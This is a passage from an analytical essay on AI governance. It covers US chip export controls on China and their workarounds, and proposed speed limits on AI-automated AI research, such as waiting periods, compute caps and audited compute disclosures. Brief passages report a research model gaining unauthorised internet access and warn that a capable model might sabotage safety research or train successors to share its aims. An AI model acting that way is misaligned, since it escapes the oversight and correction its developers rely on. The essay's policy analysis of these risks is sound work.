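Large amounts of computing power are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that became the standard unit for counting AI computing power, draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. It needs an industrial building, a grid connection and permits. However, an owner could hide a data centre underground or inside another plant, and no one can tell from a satellite image what model is training there.

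Chips are also *excludable*, meaning that whoever holds one can stop other people from using it. By contrast, anyone can copy a published algorithm almost for free. Sastry and colleagues recall that the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Computing power is *quantifiable* too. Officials can count chips and look up each one's speed, but they can't measure talent that way.

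The supply chain for AI chips is very concentrated. Nvidia designs over 90 per cent of data-centre GPUs, the type of chip that most AI runs on. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC needs to print the finest circuit patterns. Those machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a rival can't appear quickly. The ABC News explainer *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) adds that AI chips need specialised memory, which is also in short supply.

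There are good reasons to think chips are easier to govern than algorithms, but how easy depends on where they are in the supply chain. A cluster of 20,000 chips is easier to detect than a crate of them in a warehouse. Whoever holds a chip can deny others its use, and after a sale that is the customer rather than Nvidia or the US government. Production is concentrated in TSMC's factories, but the chips then pass through server makers, resellers and cloud companies in dozens of countries. Control is therefore strongest before the first sale. Sastry and colleagues recognised this, and in early 2024 they listed three ways Chinese buyers were already trying to get around the US rules: smuggling, buying chips just below the limits, and renting computing power.

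### Rules and workarounds since 2022

The October 2022 rule required a licence to sell advanced AI chips, and the equipment for making them, to China. It covered only chips that both calculated fast and exchanged data fast with other chips. Nvidia kept the calculating speed, slowed the connections, and sold the results in China as the A800 and H800. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the connection test, which brought both products under the rule. Nvidia then designed the H20, which calculates slowly enough to pass but has plenty of fast memory, so it is much better at running models than at training them. Chip designers can design to just below a published limit, but each redesign gave up some performance, so the limits did worsen the chips China could buy.

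The policy has changed direction several times since then. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that the rule would have allowed unrestricted chip exports to 18 allies and partners and limited exports to most other countries. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. It had halted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April but let them resume three months later, as Becher reports in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

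In December 2025 President Trump announced a larger relaxation, under which Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 per cent of the proceeds going to the United States. The H200 has more than six times the H20's processing performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, set out the new policy in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials had previously presumed that they would refuse any such sale. From 15 January 2026 they would consider each application on its merits, provided the chip had a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second and a "total processing performance" (TPP) below 21,000. TPP is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H200's TPP is about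 15,800.

Exporters must also show that no American customer will wait longer because of the sale, and that the buyer screens anyone who uses the chips remotely. Total shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what American customers have received, so China can get at most a third of the combined supply. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from every shipment. This requirement can also raise revenue. *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that it brings foreign-made chips into the country, where a 25 per cent import tariff presumably applies.

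All these rules concerned where chips went, but Chinese companies could still rent restricted chips in other countries. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes this loophole and the suspicion that Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, sold such access. A new rule to close this loophole took effect on 19 November 2026. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said the rule aimed to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to circumvent the existing restrictions.

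The law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how the rule works. A seller now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP (roughly 760 H200s) to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. At the chip speed assumed earlier, 760 chips would take about ten years to finish a run of 10^26 FLOP. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a cluster. Operators that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence or, in the rule's words, "face future export restrictions".

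The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exemption for qualifying American companies there. It also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster lists no changes to the January policy on the H200. So in December 2026, officials still presume they will refuse exports of Nvidia's best chips to China, consider the H200 case by case, and license large-scale rental abroad.

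The November rule depends on what sellers know about their customers' customers. Nvidia has begun to collect some of that information. According to *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026), shortly before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was to testify to Congress, the company announced that it would require the smaller cloud companies that rent out its chips to verify their users' identity and location with a special tool. A control on a physical flow now relies on an information flow, which Meadows ranked four places higher.

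### How much computing power China has

Estimates of China's share of AI computing power differ widely depending on whether they count by location or by owner. Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country* counted large clusters by location and found that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of world performance and China 15 per cent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* counted chips by owner. It estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the computing power of leading AI chips, including Huawei's, at the end of 2025, and that their share had fallen over time. The two figures can't be compared directly, because the cluster data cover only a fraction of the world's clusters and record where chips are rather than who owns them. The count by owner also excludes computing power that Chinese companies rent.

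Smuggling is harder to measure. In May 2025 Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and pointed out that one of Nvidia's newest systems weighs nearly two tonnes. On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) reports both statements. The research firm SemiAnalysis puts the amount of restricted Nvidia chips that have reached China at more than 1.5 gigawatts, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

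An Nvidia server with eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, so 1.5 gigawatts would run nearly 1.2 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world total at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s in May 2026, so China's 5 per cent share is about one million. If that share doesn't already include the restricted chips, they would roughly double China's computing power. This calculation is rough because newer chips do more work per watt, cooling takes some of the power, and the 1.5 gigawatts is one firm's estimate. But even half as many chips would mean that the controls are failing to stop a large number of them.

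China's own production is smaller than either figure. *BIS Reverses Course*, a blog post by the data-centre contractor Introl, calculates that the January 2026 policy could allow up to 900,000 H200s or their equivalent into China, which it says is twice the country's domestic capacity for the year. That implies a domestic capacity of about 450,000. At 3.3-fold growth, the world added some 14 million H100 equivalents in the year to May 2026, and the H200 calculates about as fast as the H100, so Chinese factories could supply about 3 per cent of a year's additions. The source is weak, and the number could easily be off by a factor of two, but the share would still be small. The change in licensing policy alone could have let in nearly as many chips as all Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025.

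The run of 10^26 FLOP described earlier needs only about 30,000 of China's million or two chips. The controls therefore can't stop a large Chinese developer from training a model of that size, unless the chips are scattered among so many owners that nobody can assemble a cluster. They do limit how many experiments Chinese researchers can run and how many people, or AI agents, their models can serve. Those limits matter because, as Sastry and colleagues point out, most AI computing power goes into running models rather than training them.

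*US vs China*, an unsigned web page that draws on Stanford's AI Index, puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percentage points in early 2026, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 points in early 2023. The 2026 figure is based on votes from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. Most users can't tell a good answer from a better one on the hardest tasks, so the gap on those tasks may be wider than the votes show.

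A small gap is roughly what one should expect even if the controls deprive China of most of the chips it wants. At the yearly growth rates used earlier for compute thresholds, about 4.5-fold for frontier training compute and sixfold for algorithms, *effective* compute grows 27 times a year. A country that has the same algorithms but only 1/*r* of the compute reaches each level of ability late by

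lag in years = ln *r* / ln 27

A tenfold shortage of chips produces a lag of ln 10 / ln 27 = 0.70 years, or a little over eight months. Doubling China's chips would shorten the lag by ln 2 / ln 27 = 0.21 years, about two and a half months. On these assumptions, all the smuggling that SemiAnalysis reports would gain China less than three months of frontier progress. Halving China's chips would lengthen the lag by only the same two and a half months, which is discouraging for people who want tighter controls. A given shortage causes a shorter lag when AI improves faster.

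### What would have happened without the controls

Judging what the controls achieved requires comparing China's lag with what would have happened without them, which the two sides disagree about.

Supporters of the controls credit them with China's small and falling share of chips. They can also cite smuggling, since nobody would bother to smuggle chips that the buyer could legally replace with something as good. Smuggling is fairly strong evidence that the controls hinder Chinese buyers, but it doesn't show how much, and China might have had few chips anyway. *US vs China* puts American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion in 2025 and China's at $12.4 billion. China's share of the combined total is about 4 per cent, close to its share of chips. A lack of money alone could therefore explain the shortage, although private investment leaves out state spending, and investors may be avoiding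 Chinese AI because they know it can't get chips.

Critics reply that the controls have helped Chinese companies learn to do without American ones. Castellano (2026), in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, argues that Washington may have given Huawei, Cambricon and other chip designers a market opening that years of subsidies could not. Critics add that scarcity has forced Chinese laboratories to get more out of each chip. If either argument is right, the controls would have delayed China only briefly while making it a stronger competitor.

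The claim about efficiency seems the weaker of the two. A developer that doubles the efficiency of its algorithms gains as much as if it had doubled its chips, however many it has, and Sastry and colleagues note that the incentive to do this was already very strong. Showing that the controls strengthened it would require comparing Chinese and American models trained with the same compute, before and after 2022, and finding that the Chinese ones improved faster. Even then, the finding could reflect better imitation, because anyone can copy published algorithms.

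The claim about self-sufficiency is harder to dismiss, and it depends on whether orders or equipment limit the output of Chinese chip factories. The controls on chips send more orders to Huawei, but the controls on chipmaking machines limit how many it can fill. If Huawei already sells everything it can make, additional orders mostly lengthen the queue, and the chip controls do the United States little harm. If its factories have spare capacity, every Nvidia chip kept out of China gives Huawei a sale and money for its next design. Large-scale smuggling suggests that good domestic chips are scarce, and so that equipment is the limit for now. Higher profits could still pay for better equipment later.

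The reversals of 2025 and 2026 should offer another test. If American restrictions cause Chinese buyers to turn to Huawei, those buyers ought to turn back when the restrictions ease. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists an open database of AI chip imports, built from customs records and domestic production data, that could help show whether they did. One early sign suggests they did not. On the day BIS announced the January relaxation, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) noted that David Sacks, then a White House adviser, had said China was "rejecting" the H200.

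Critics can take the rejection as proof that the controls made China decide never to rely on American chips again, while supporters can take it as proof that China always wanted independence and would have pursued it under any American policy. The history slightly favours the supporters' view, since China's government set targets for making its own chips in the *Made in China 2025* plan, seven years before the first of these controls. But a government can hold a goal for years without spending much on it, so the test is whether spending on Chinese chips, and their output, rose faster after October 2022 than the earlier plans would have produced.

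On the evidence so far, the controls have probably cut China's computing power substantially, and this has probably set its best models back by months. In the long run, the controls' larger effect may be to make China self-sufficient in chips. But Chinese production still supplies only about 3 per cent of the computing power the world adds each year, far too little to make the controls pointless.

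### Using up a bottleneck

While the stock of chips is growing this fast, control over their supply should rank much higher than tenth. Few other AI policy measures can have as large an effect as quickly, because a handful of companies make the chips that every frontier developer needs, and a government with authority over those companies can change another country's access in a few weeks.

This leverage is temporary, however. ASML's machines are hard to copy, which gives the United States years and perhaps longer, but each refusal to sell them increases the reward for copying them. Sastry and colleagues warn that restricting Chinese access strengthens the incentive to build a supply chain without American involvement. The value of a bottleneck is its effect per year multiplied by the number of years it lasts, and tightening controls tends to increase the yearly effect but reduce the number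 of years.

Export controls work especially badly when a government switches them on and off. Chinese companies lost access to the H20 in April 2025 and regained it in July, which taught them that their supply depended on American politics and gave them a strong reason to invest in alternatives. The chips that arrived between restrictions also kept the companies' models close to the frontier. A steady policy, whether strict or permissive, would have avoided at least one of these effects.

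A government with limited staff would do better to assign them near the factory, where a single check covers thousands of chips, than to tracking resellers. Suppliers like TSMC and ASML are few and visible, and their products are nearly impossible to replace. Cloud customers are harder to control because there are many of them, and they can set up a new company in another country faster than a regulator can add that country to a list.

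Denying chips to a rival makes sense to people who believe that AI is a race with China, but Sastry and colleagues describe other uses for the supply bottleneck, such as an international registry of chips or checks on who is carrying out very large training runs. These depend on China getting its chips from the shared supply chain. If denial leads China to build its own, the United States loses influence over Chinese AI, and any later US-China agreement to limit dangerous training becomes harder to verify.

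## Speed limits on using AI to build AI

Export controls limit how many chips a country has, but they don't affect what a company does with the chips it already owns. Frontier developers now use many of theirs to run AI models that help build the next models. In this reinforcing loop, a better model writes more of the code and runs more of the experiments, so the next model comes sooner and does even more of the work. AI researchers call this process *recursive self-improvement*. It might cause very rapid growth, which they call an *intelligence explosion*.

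AI has helped build AI in limited ways for years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives the examples of AI that makes chips do arithmetic more efficiently and AI that writes code for filtering data. In the most extreme case he describes, a model would build its successor, which would build another, without any human intervening or understanding what was going on. He thinks AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon, and that it would be dangerous for any company to let it.

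### How fast the loop is turning

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on how much research its models do. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents (AI systems that work through a task by themselves) completed 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of the checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of the tasks that involved writing code to serve models to users. The researchers who used the agents most ran up bills of $23,000 a day.

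Speeding up some tasks doesn't speed up research by the same factor, because the slowest step limits the overall pace. If agents did four-fifths of the work instantly and people did the remaining fifth at the old speed, research would go only five times faster. In its earlier report of the same name, from September, OpenAI warns that overall progress probably won't keep up with its measures of activity. It also announced in that report that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI wants to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

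*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) measures ability rather than activity. It tracks the *time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. On METR's tasks, which are mostly software, the time horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months, or tenfold a year. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours.

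The most direct evidence of the loop comes from inside Anthropic, which gave METR unusual access. METR estimated that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as they used to, though it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI causes perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). The estimate sharply shortened the forecasts of their group, the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning an AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without it. In August, the group member with the shortest forecast had given even odds of this happening before 2029.

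Outsiders can't check METR's estimate. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, highlights METR's finding of no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration. This finding matters more than the exact multiple, because a loop that speeds up research 1.7-fold and then stalls would not be an emergency.

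Meadows would advise slowing a feedback loop like using AI to build AI before trying to improve the checks on it. Fast growth and slow correction favour her advice, and both seem to be present here.

### Emergency stops and waiting periods

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support international work on technical and political ways to control the speed of automated AI development. It had 1,224 signatures when Mowshowitz quoted it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,300 in September. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories included senior executives. Mowshowitz stresses that the signatories are asking for the means to slow down later, not for a slowdown now.

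OpenAI stopped some of its training several times that summer and autumn. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said a security breach involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, forced the company to pause training. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access.

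These pauses work like a balancing loop. The company stops after something goes wrong, fixes the problem and then returns to full speed. It can only respond this way to problems that somebody notices, and the pauses don't change its speed between incidents.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. His November essay proposes a *waiting period*, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to make future models more capable. He suggests that the law initially set the period at 60 to 90 days and let a qualified agency lengthen it substantially. The company could still sell the model or use it for other work.

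Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For the first 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model in research aimed at making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) describes the gap between this and the longer period Amodei recommends as a sign of commercial pressure on the company. Anthropic may lengthen the wait. It has also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, and it says the delay freed staff who found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

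The table below gives two sets of estimates of how much time the waits would gain. The second and third columns come from Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. The last column comes from Gould and Bostock (2026), *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, and is for AI far beyond human ability in general.

| Length of wait | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can automate nearly all white-collar work | Delay until superintelligence |
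|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

The two sets of figures agree fairly well, but both come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI takeoff, so an error in that model would affect both. Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions. They also rest on the generous assumption that companies apply the wait to every small improvement, starting in January 2027, but Anthropic's promise covers only models that advance the frontier.

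Gould and Bostock explain that the delays are modest because, while the newest model waits, research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. Amodei hopes that pacing might gain "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capabilities, and a 60-day wait gains about a third of a year. Postponing pretraining gains even less. Lifland's median estimate for a six-week postponement is two to three days, because the company's other research continues, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The 18,000 fixes are therefore a better argument for the postponement than the time it gained.

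Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is scathing about the 14-day wait, comparing Anthropic to someone driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. He is roughly right about the size of the effect. Lifland is kinder and calls the wait "non-negligible", partly because it gives a company practice in a technique it may need to use more strictly.

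### Rationing the compute for research

The AI Futures Project would rather limit how much compute goes into research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that each company first log and classify every job that runs on its chips and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an independent auditor to verify. They call these reports *verified compute allocation disclosures*. The company would then cap the share of its compute that goes to *capabilities research*, meaning any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer.

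Their illustration shows how large the shift would be.

| Use of a company's compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Larsen and Dean "roughly estimate" that a cap of 15 per cent from January 2027, slightly stricter than the one illustrated, would delay the intelligence explosion by one year compared with a scenario in which nobody slows down. The estimate depends mainly on assumptions about how much research slows when it gets less compute and how long the explosion would take to arrive without the cap.

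Some arithmetic shows how the two combine. Going from 64 to 15 per cent divides research compute by 4.3. If the speed of research is proportional to compute, everything takes 4.3 times as long, so a cap delays the explosion by a year if it was otherwise 3.7 months away:

3.7 × 4.3 − 3.7 ≈ 12 months

If speed depends only on the square root of compute, research slows by a factor of 2.1, and the same one-year delay requires the intelligence explosion to be about 11 months away. A year is therefore a reasonable estimate of the delay for people who expect a superhuman AI researcher during 2027. People who expect one later should expect a longer delay, because the cap would slow research for the whole period.

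The estimate also assumes that companies obey the cap and that little of their other compute improves capabilities. Because the cap is a share of a company's total compute, it also allows more research as the supply of chips grows. If a company's compute grows 3.3-fold a year, as the world's has, 15 per cent of it will equal the original 64 per cent after about 15 months (3.3^1.2 ≈ 4.3). The company would then have as much compute for research as it had before the cap, though research would still be slower than it would have been without one. Larsen and Dean say a year is most likely too short to prevent AI from taking over, and they want governments to use the time to set up something more durable.

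*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), an August post by the same group, has stricter versions of both ideas. Companies would have to spend at least 70 per cent of their compute on customers and at least 25 per cent on published safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for everything else. Alternatively, they could do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Once there are people who can assess risk well, the post suggests regulators could replace these rules with a direct limit on risk, such as less than 1 per cent existential risk a month. A risk of 1 per cent a month would still add up to about 11 per cent over a year.

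### A toy model of the loop

A simple equation makes it easier to see how a wait differs from a cap. Let *n* be the number of model generations completed since the start, and let *t* be time in months. Suppose that research begins at a speed of one generation every six months and that each generation makes it 1.5 times faster:

*n*′(*t*) = (1/6) × 1.5^*n*(*t*)

Here *n*′ is the number of generations completed per month. With *n* = 0 at the start, the solution is

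*n*(*t*) = −ln(1 − *t* × ln 1.5 / 6) / ln 1.5

The first generation takes 4.9 months, and each later one takes two-thirds as long as the one before it (3.3 months, then 2.2, and so on). The times for infinitely many generations therefore add up to a finite total, *t* = 6/ln 1.5, or about 14.8 months. No real process can complete infinitely many generations, so the equation stops being usable at that point.

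Now suppose that research may use only models at least three months old. Its speed then depends on how many generations were complete three months ago:

*n*′(*t*) = (1/6) × 1.5^*n*(*t* − 3), with *n* = 0 until *t* = 0

For the first three months, research continues at its initial speed and completes half a generation. The results of those months set the speed for the next three, and so on. Because the speed in each three-month period depends only on earlier results, which are finite, *n* stays finite at every date. At month 15, just after the original equation has broken down, *n* is about 3.8.

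The last column of this table shows a different policy, in which a cap on compute halves the speed of research and there is no wait.

| Generation | Month completed, no limit | With a three-month wait | With research at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 9.9 |
| 2 | 8.2 | 10.0 | 16.4 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 13.1 | 20.8 |
| 4 | 11.9 | 15.4 | 23.7 |
| 9 | 14.4 | 21.0 | 28.8 |

The wait delays the first generation by less than a month but the ninth by more than six, because the loss grows as the loop speeds up. The cap delays every generation in the same proportion from the start, but *n* still becomes infinite, at 29.6 months instead of 14.8. This fits the view in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) that caps are about as good as waits or slightly better. Ideally, elifland and romeo would combine the two to get the cap's immediate slowdown and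 the wait's structural benefits.

The three-month wait keeps *n* finite but offers little reassurance, because *n* still reaches about 19 by month 24 and keeps accelerating. A fixed wait replaces an explosion with extremely fast growth a few months later, which is presumably why Amodei wants an agency to be able to lengthen the wait.

The equation leaves out a lot, most importantly the limits set by compute. It assumes that better AI researchers can always go faster, but they need chips for their experiments, and the number of chips grows much more slowly than *n*. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a standard economic formula in which research labour can only partly replace compute. With one plausible setting, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up AI software progress only about 30-fold. The toy model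 reaches that speed after 8.4 generations, so a ceiling at 30 would keep the speed from becoming infinite but still allow most of what people fear. Forethought also quotes Epoch AI as saying there is no good estimate of the number that sets the ceiling.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives compute a much larger role. In its model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. But the model assumes that algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments, which the paper acknowledges rules out explosive AI progress driven by software alone.

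The choice of policy depends partly on which of these is closer to the truth. If a shortage of chips holds research back, a cap slows it a lot and a wait hardly matters, since better AI researchers would have spent that time waiting for chips anyway. If ideas and labour are the constraint, the wait matters more. The toy model also leaves out training time, which can delay the real loop by weeks or months per model, and the possibility that improvements become harder to find.

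### Eighteen months of legislation

Laws take effect slowly compared with this loop. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the US Congress, would take 18 months to start. If the time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would double five times in that period, a 32-fold increase. Models that can handle a 27-hour task today would then handle one of about 860 hours, or five months of full-time work. The trend might not continue, but if it does, a company that prepares for the law based on today's models would find its preparations out of date when the measures start.

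Growth during a delay depends only on the ratio of the delay to the doubling time. Halving the legal delay to nine months would reduce the growth factor from 32 to 5.7, and so would slowing progress until each doubling took 7.2 months. The case for Meadows's preference, slowing the loop, therefore depends on whether it is easier than speeding up legislation. Companies have an advantage here because they can start a waiting period tomorrow. Even if Congress passed a law this month, an 18-month delay would last until June 2028, after the date by which Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher.

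A company that voluntarily slows down alone loses ground to its competitors. Axios describes the AI companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would prefer a general slowdown but does better by racing, whatever the others do. Amodei's answer is a "race to the top". He says that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic because of some safety practice, those companies become much more interested in that practice. That may work for practices that demand little of a company. It seems much less likely to work for one that delays a company's progress by months, so I expect long waits only where a law applies to everybody.

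### Rivals, evasion and lost benefits

American critics worry that China would gain on the US, because a law in one country doesn't bind companies in another. Amodei shares this worry, and rejects a full stop partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. By the formula used earlier for export controls, a ninefold shortage of compute puts China about eight months behind (ln 9 / ln 27 = 0.67 years). A cap that delayed only American companies by a year would erase that lead. A 14-day wait would delay them by two to four weeks, a small fraction of it.

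There are two good replies. Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of American ones and could steal American algorithms and models. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's real advantage is having nine times China's AI compute, and that this will matter more as AI does more of the research.

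Based on Parrack's figure, the United States would still use about twice as much compute as China on capabilities research under the cap. If China has one unit of compute and spends 64 per cent of it on this research, it uses 0.64 units. The United States, with nine units and a 15 per cent cap, would use 1.35. This supports the view that the United States can slow down without falling behind. The argument is weaker if China pools its compute while American companies keep theirs separate, an objection Parrack also considers. Three equal American companies would each have 0.45 units for research, less than China's 0.64. The case for slowing down also covers only a slowdown of about a year. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and would therefore require an agreement with China.

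Companies could evade even domestic limits. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a company can get around almost any limit, including a waiting period, by doing the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors. He therefore wants verified disclosures to come first. In the supplements to the web version of their proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) admit that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a company could use outside compute or label capabilities research as something else. They think extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of all compute, a company with a cap of 15 per cent could be using 21 per cent, and its research compute would fall by a factor of 3 instead of 4.3.

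One of their checks is to publish descriptions of, say, 30 projects outside capabilities research, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they use. A disguised project that used a tenth of that compute would escape the sample 4 per cent of the time (0.9^30). One that used a hundredth would escape 74 per cent of the time, but if a new sample were drawn every two weeks, it would have only a 9 per cent chance of escaping eight in a row. Random checks should therefore catch large or long-running disguised projects, if readers can recognise capabilities research from a description.

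Waiting periods are harder to define. Amodei's rule applies to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could release a series of small improvements and claim that none was significant. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains more generally that nobody knows what pacing means or how it would work, and warns that policymakers will turn to a flawed version if nobody develops a better one in time. A rule based on a model's age, such as the nine-month rule, avoids arguments about significance but still needs a clear definition of when training ended.

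As with a limit on pretraining loss, progress might build up during a slowdown and then arrive all at once. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, which discusses limits on training compute, concludes that this happens only if the limit suddenly ends or fails and progress can largely catch up to where it would have been. By that test, a compute cap is riskier than a wait. A company that has moved half its chips to serving customers could move them back within days, whereas ending a 60-day wait releases models that are at most 60 days old.

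Slowing progress also delays the benefits of AI. Amodei writes in his September essay that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, and a one-year delay would mean similar losses for other families. But Larsen and Dean's cap would give customers more of today's AI, because it would raise customers' share of compute from 19 to 51 per cent. How much that makes up for the delay depends on how much better the later models would have been.

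Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models this choice. A company divides its compute among customers, capabilities research and safety research. A regulator limits how much service customers may give up and how late new capabilities may arrive. The extra compute for safety should come from customers if finishing the frontier models sooner would greatly improve services. Otherwise, some should come from capabilities research as well. In the main scenario, taking compute from customers early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the initial danger is lower. The best rule tested that also slows capabilities research reduces the chance by less than one additional percentage point.

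This result weakens the case for speed limits, because it suggests that spending more on safety matters and slowing down adds almost nothing. But it depends on how reliably compute turns into knowledge about safety, which nobody has measured. If safety research instead takes calendar time, because people have to understand results and institutions have to respond, slowing down helps more than it does in the model. A remaining 14 per cent chance of catastrophe is also high enough to justify looking for other measures.

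Finally, safety researchers need strong models, both to study and to work with, and a complete halt to training would leave them with none better than today's. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher. The blog Noahpinion offers some evidence for this, reporting that Anthropic's models improved performance on an open problem in AI safety by 97 per cent, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time improved it by 23 per cent.

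Amodei's waiting period largely avoids this problem because it forbids only research aimed at improving capabilities. Safety researchers could use a new model from the first day and would be the only researchers using it for two or three months. The compute cap is less favorable to them. It nearly triples the compute for non-capabilities research, but it counts any work that helps both safety and capabilities as capabilities research, and much of the most useful safety work does both. Lifland and colleagues also warn that a model capable enough to do research of any kind may be capable of sabotaging it or of training its successor to share its aims.

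## Disclosure and outside evaluators

A speed limit on AI research means little unless outsiders can tell whether a company is keeping to it, so its supporters want audited figures on compute use first. Meadows ranks information flows sixth on her list, above all numbers, buffers, physical structures and feedback loops. She argues that systems often go wrong because the people making decisions never learn the consequences. Owners of fishing boats, for example, keep buying boats as the fish disappear. They get no warning from the price, because scarce fish sell for more and so reward more fishing.

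Giving such people the missing information creates a new feedback loop, whereas changing a number only adjusts an existing one. It is also usually cheaper than rebuilding anything physical. If the information reaches the right person in a form that is hard to ignore, behaviour can change without a fine or a ban. Meadows had two favourite examples of this, and researchers have since studied both kinds of case closely.

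### Smokestacks and electricity meters

In 1986 Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory, which makes American factories report their releases of listed toxic chemicals every year, and the government publishes the figures. Meadows stresses that the law set no limits or fines for the emissions themselves, but reports that emissions fell 40 per cent by 1990.

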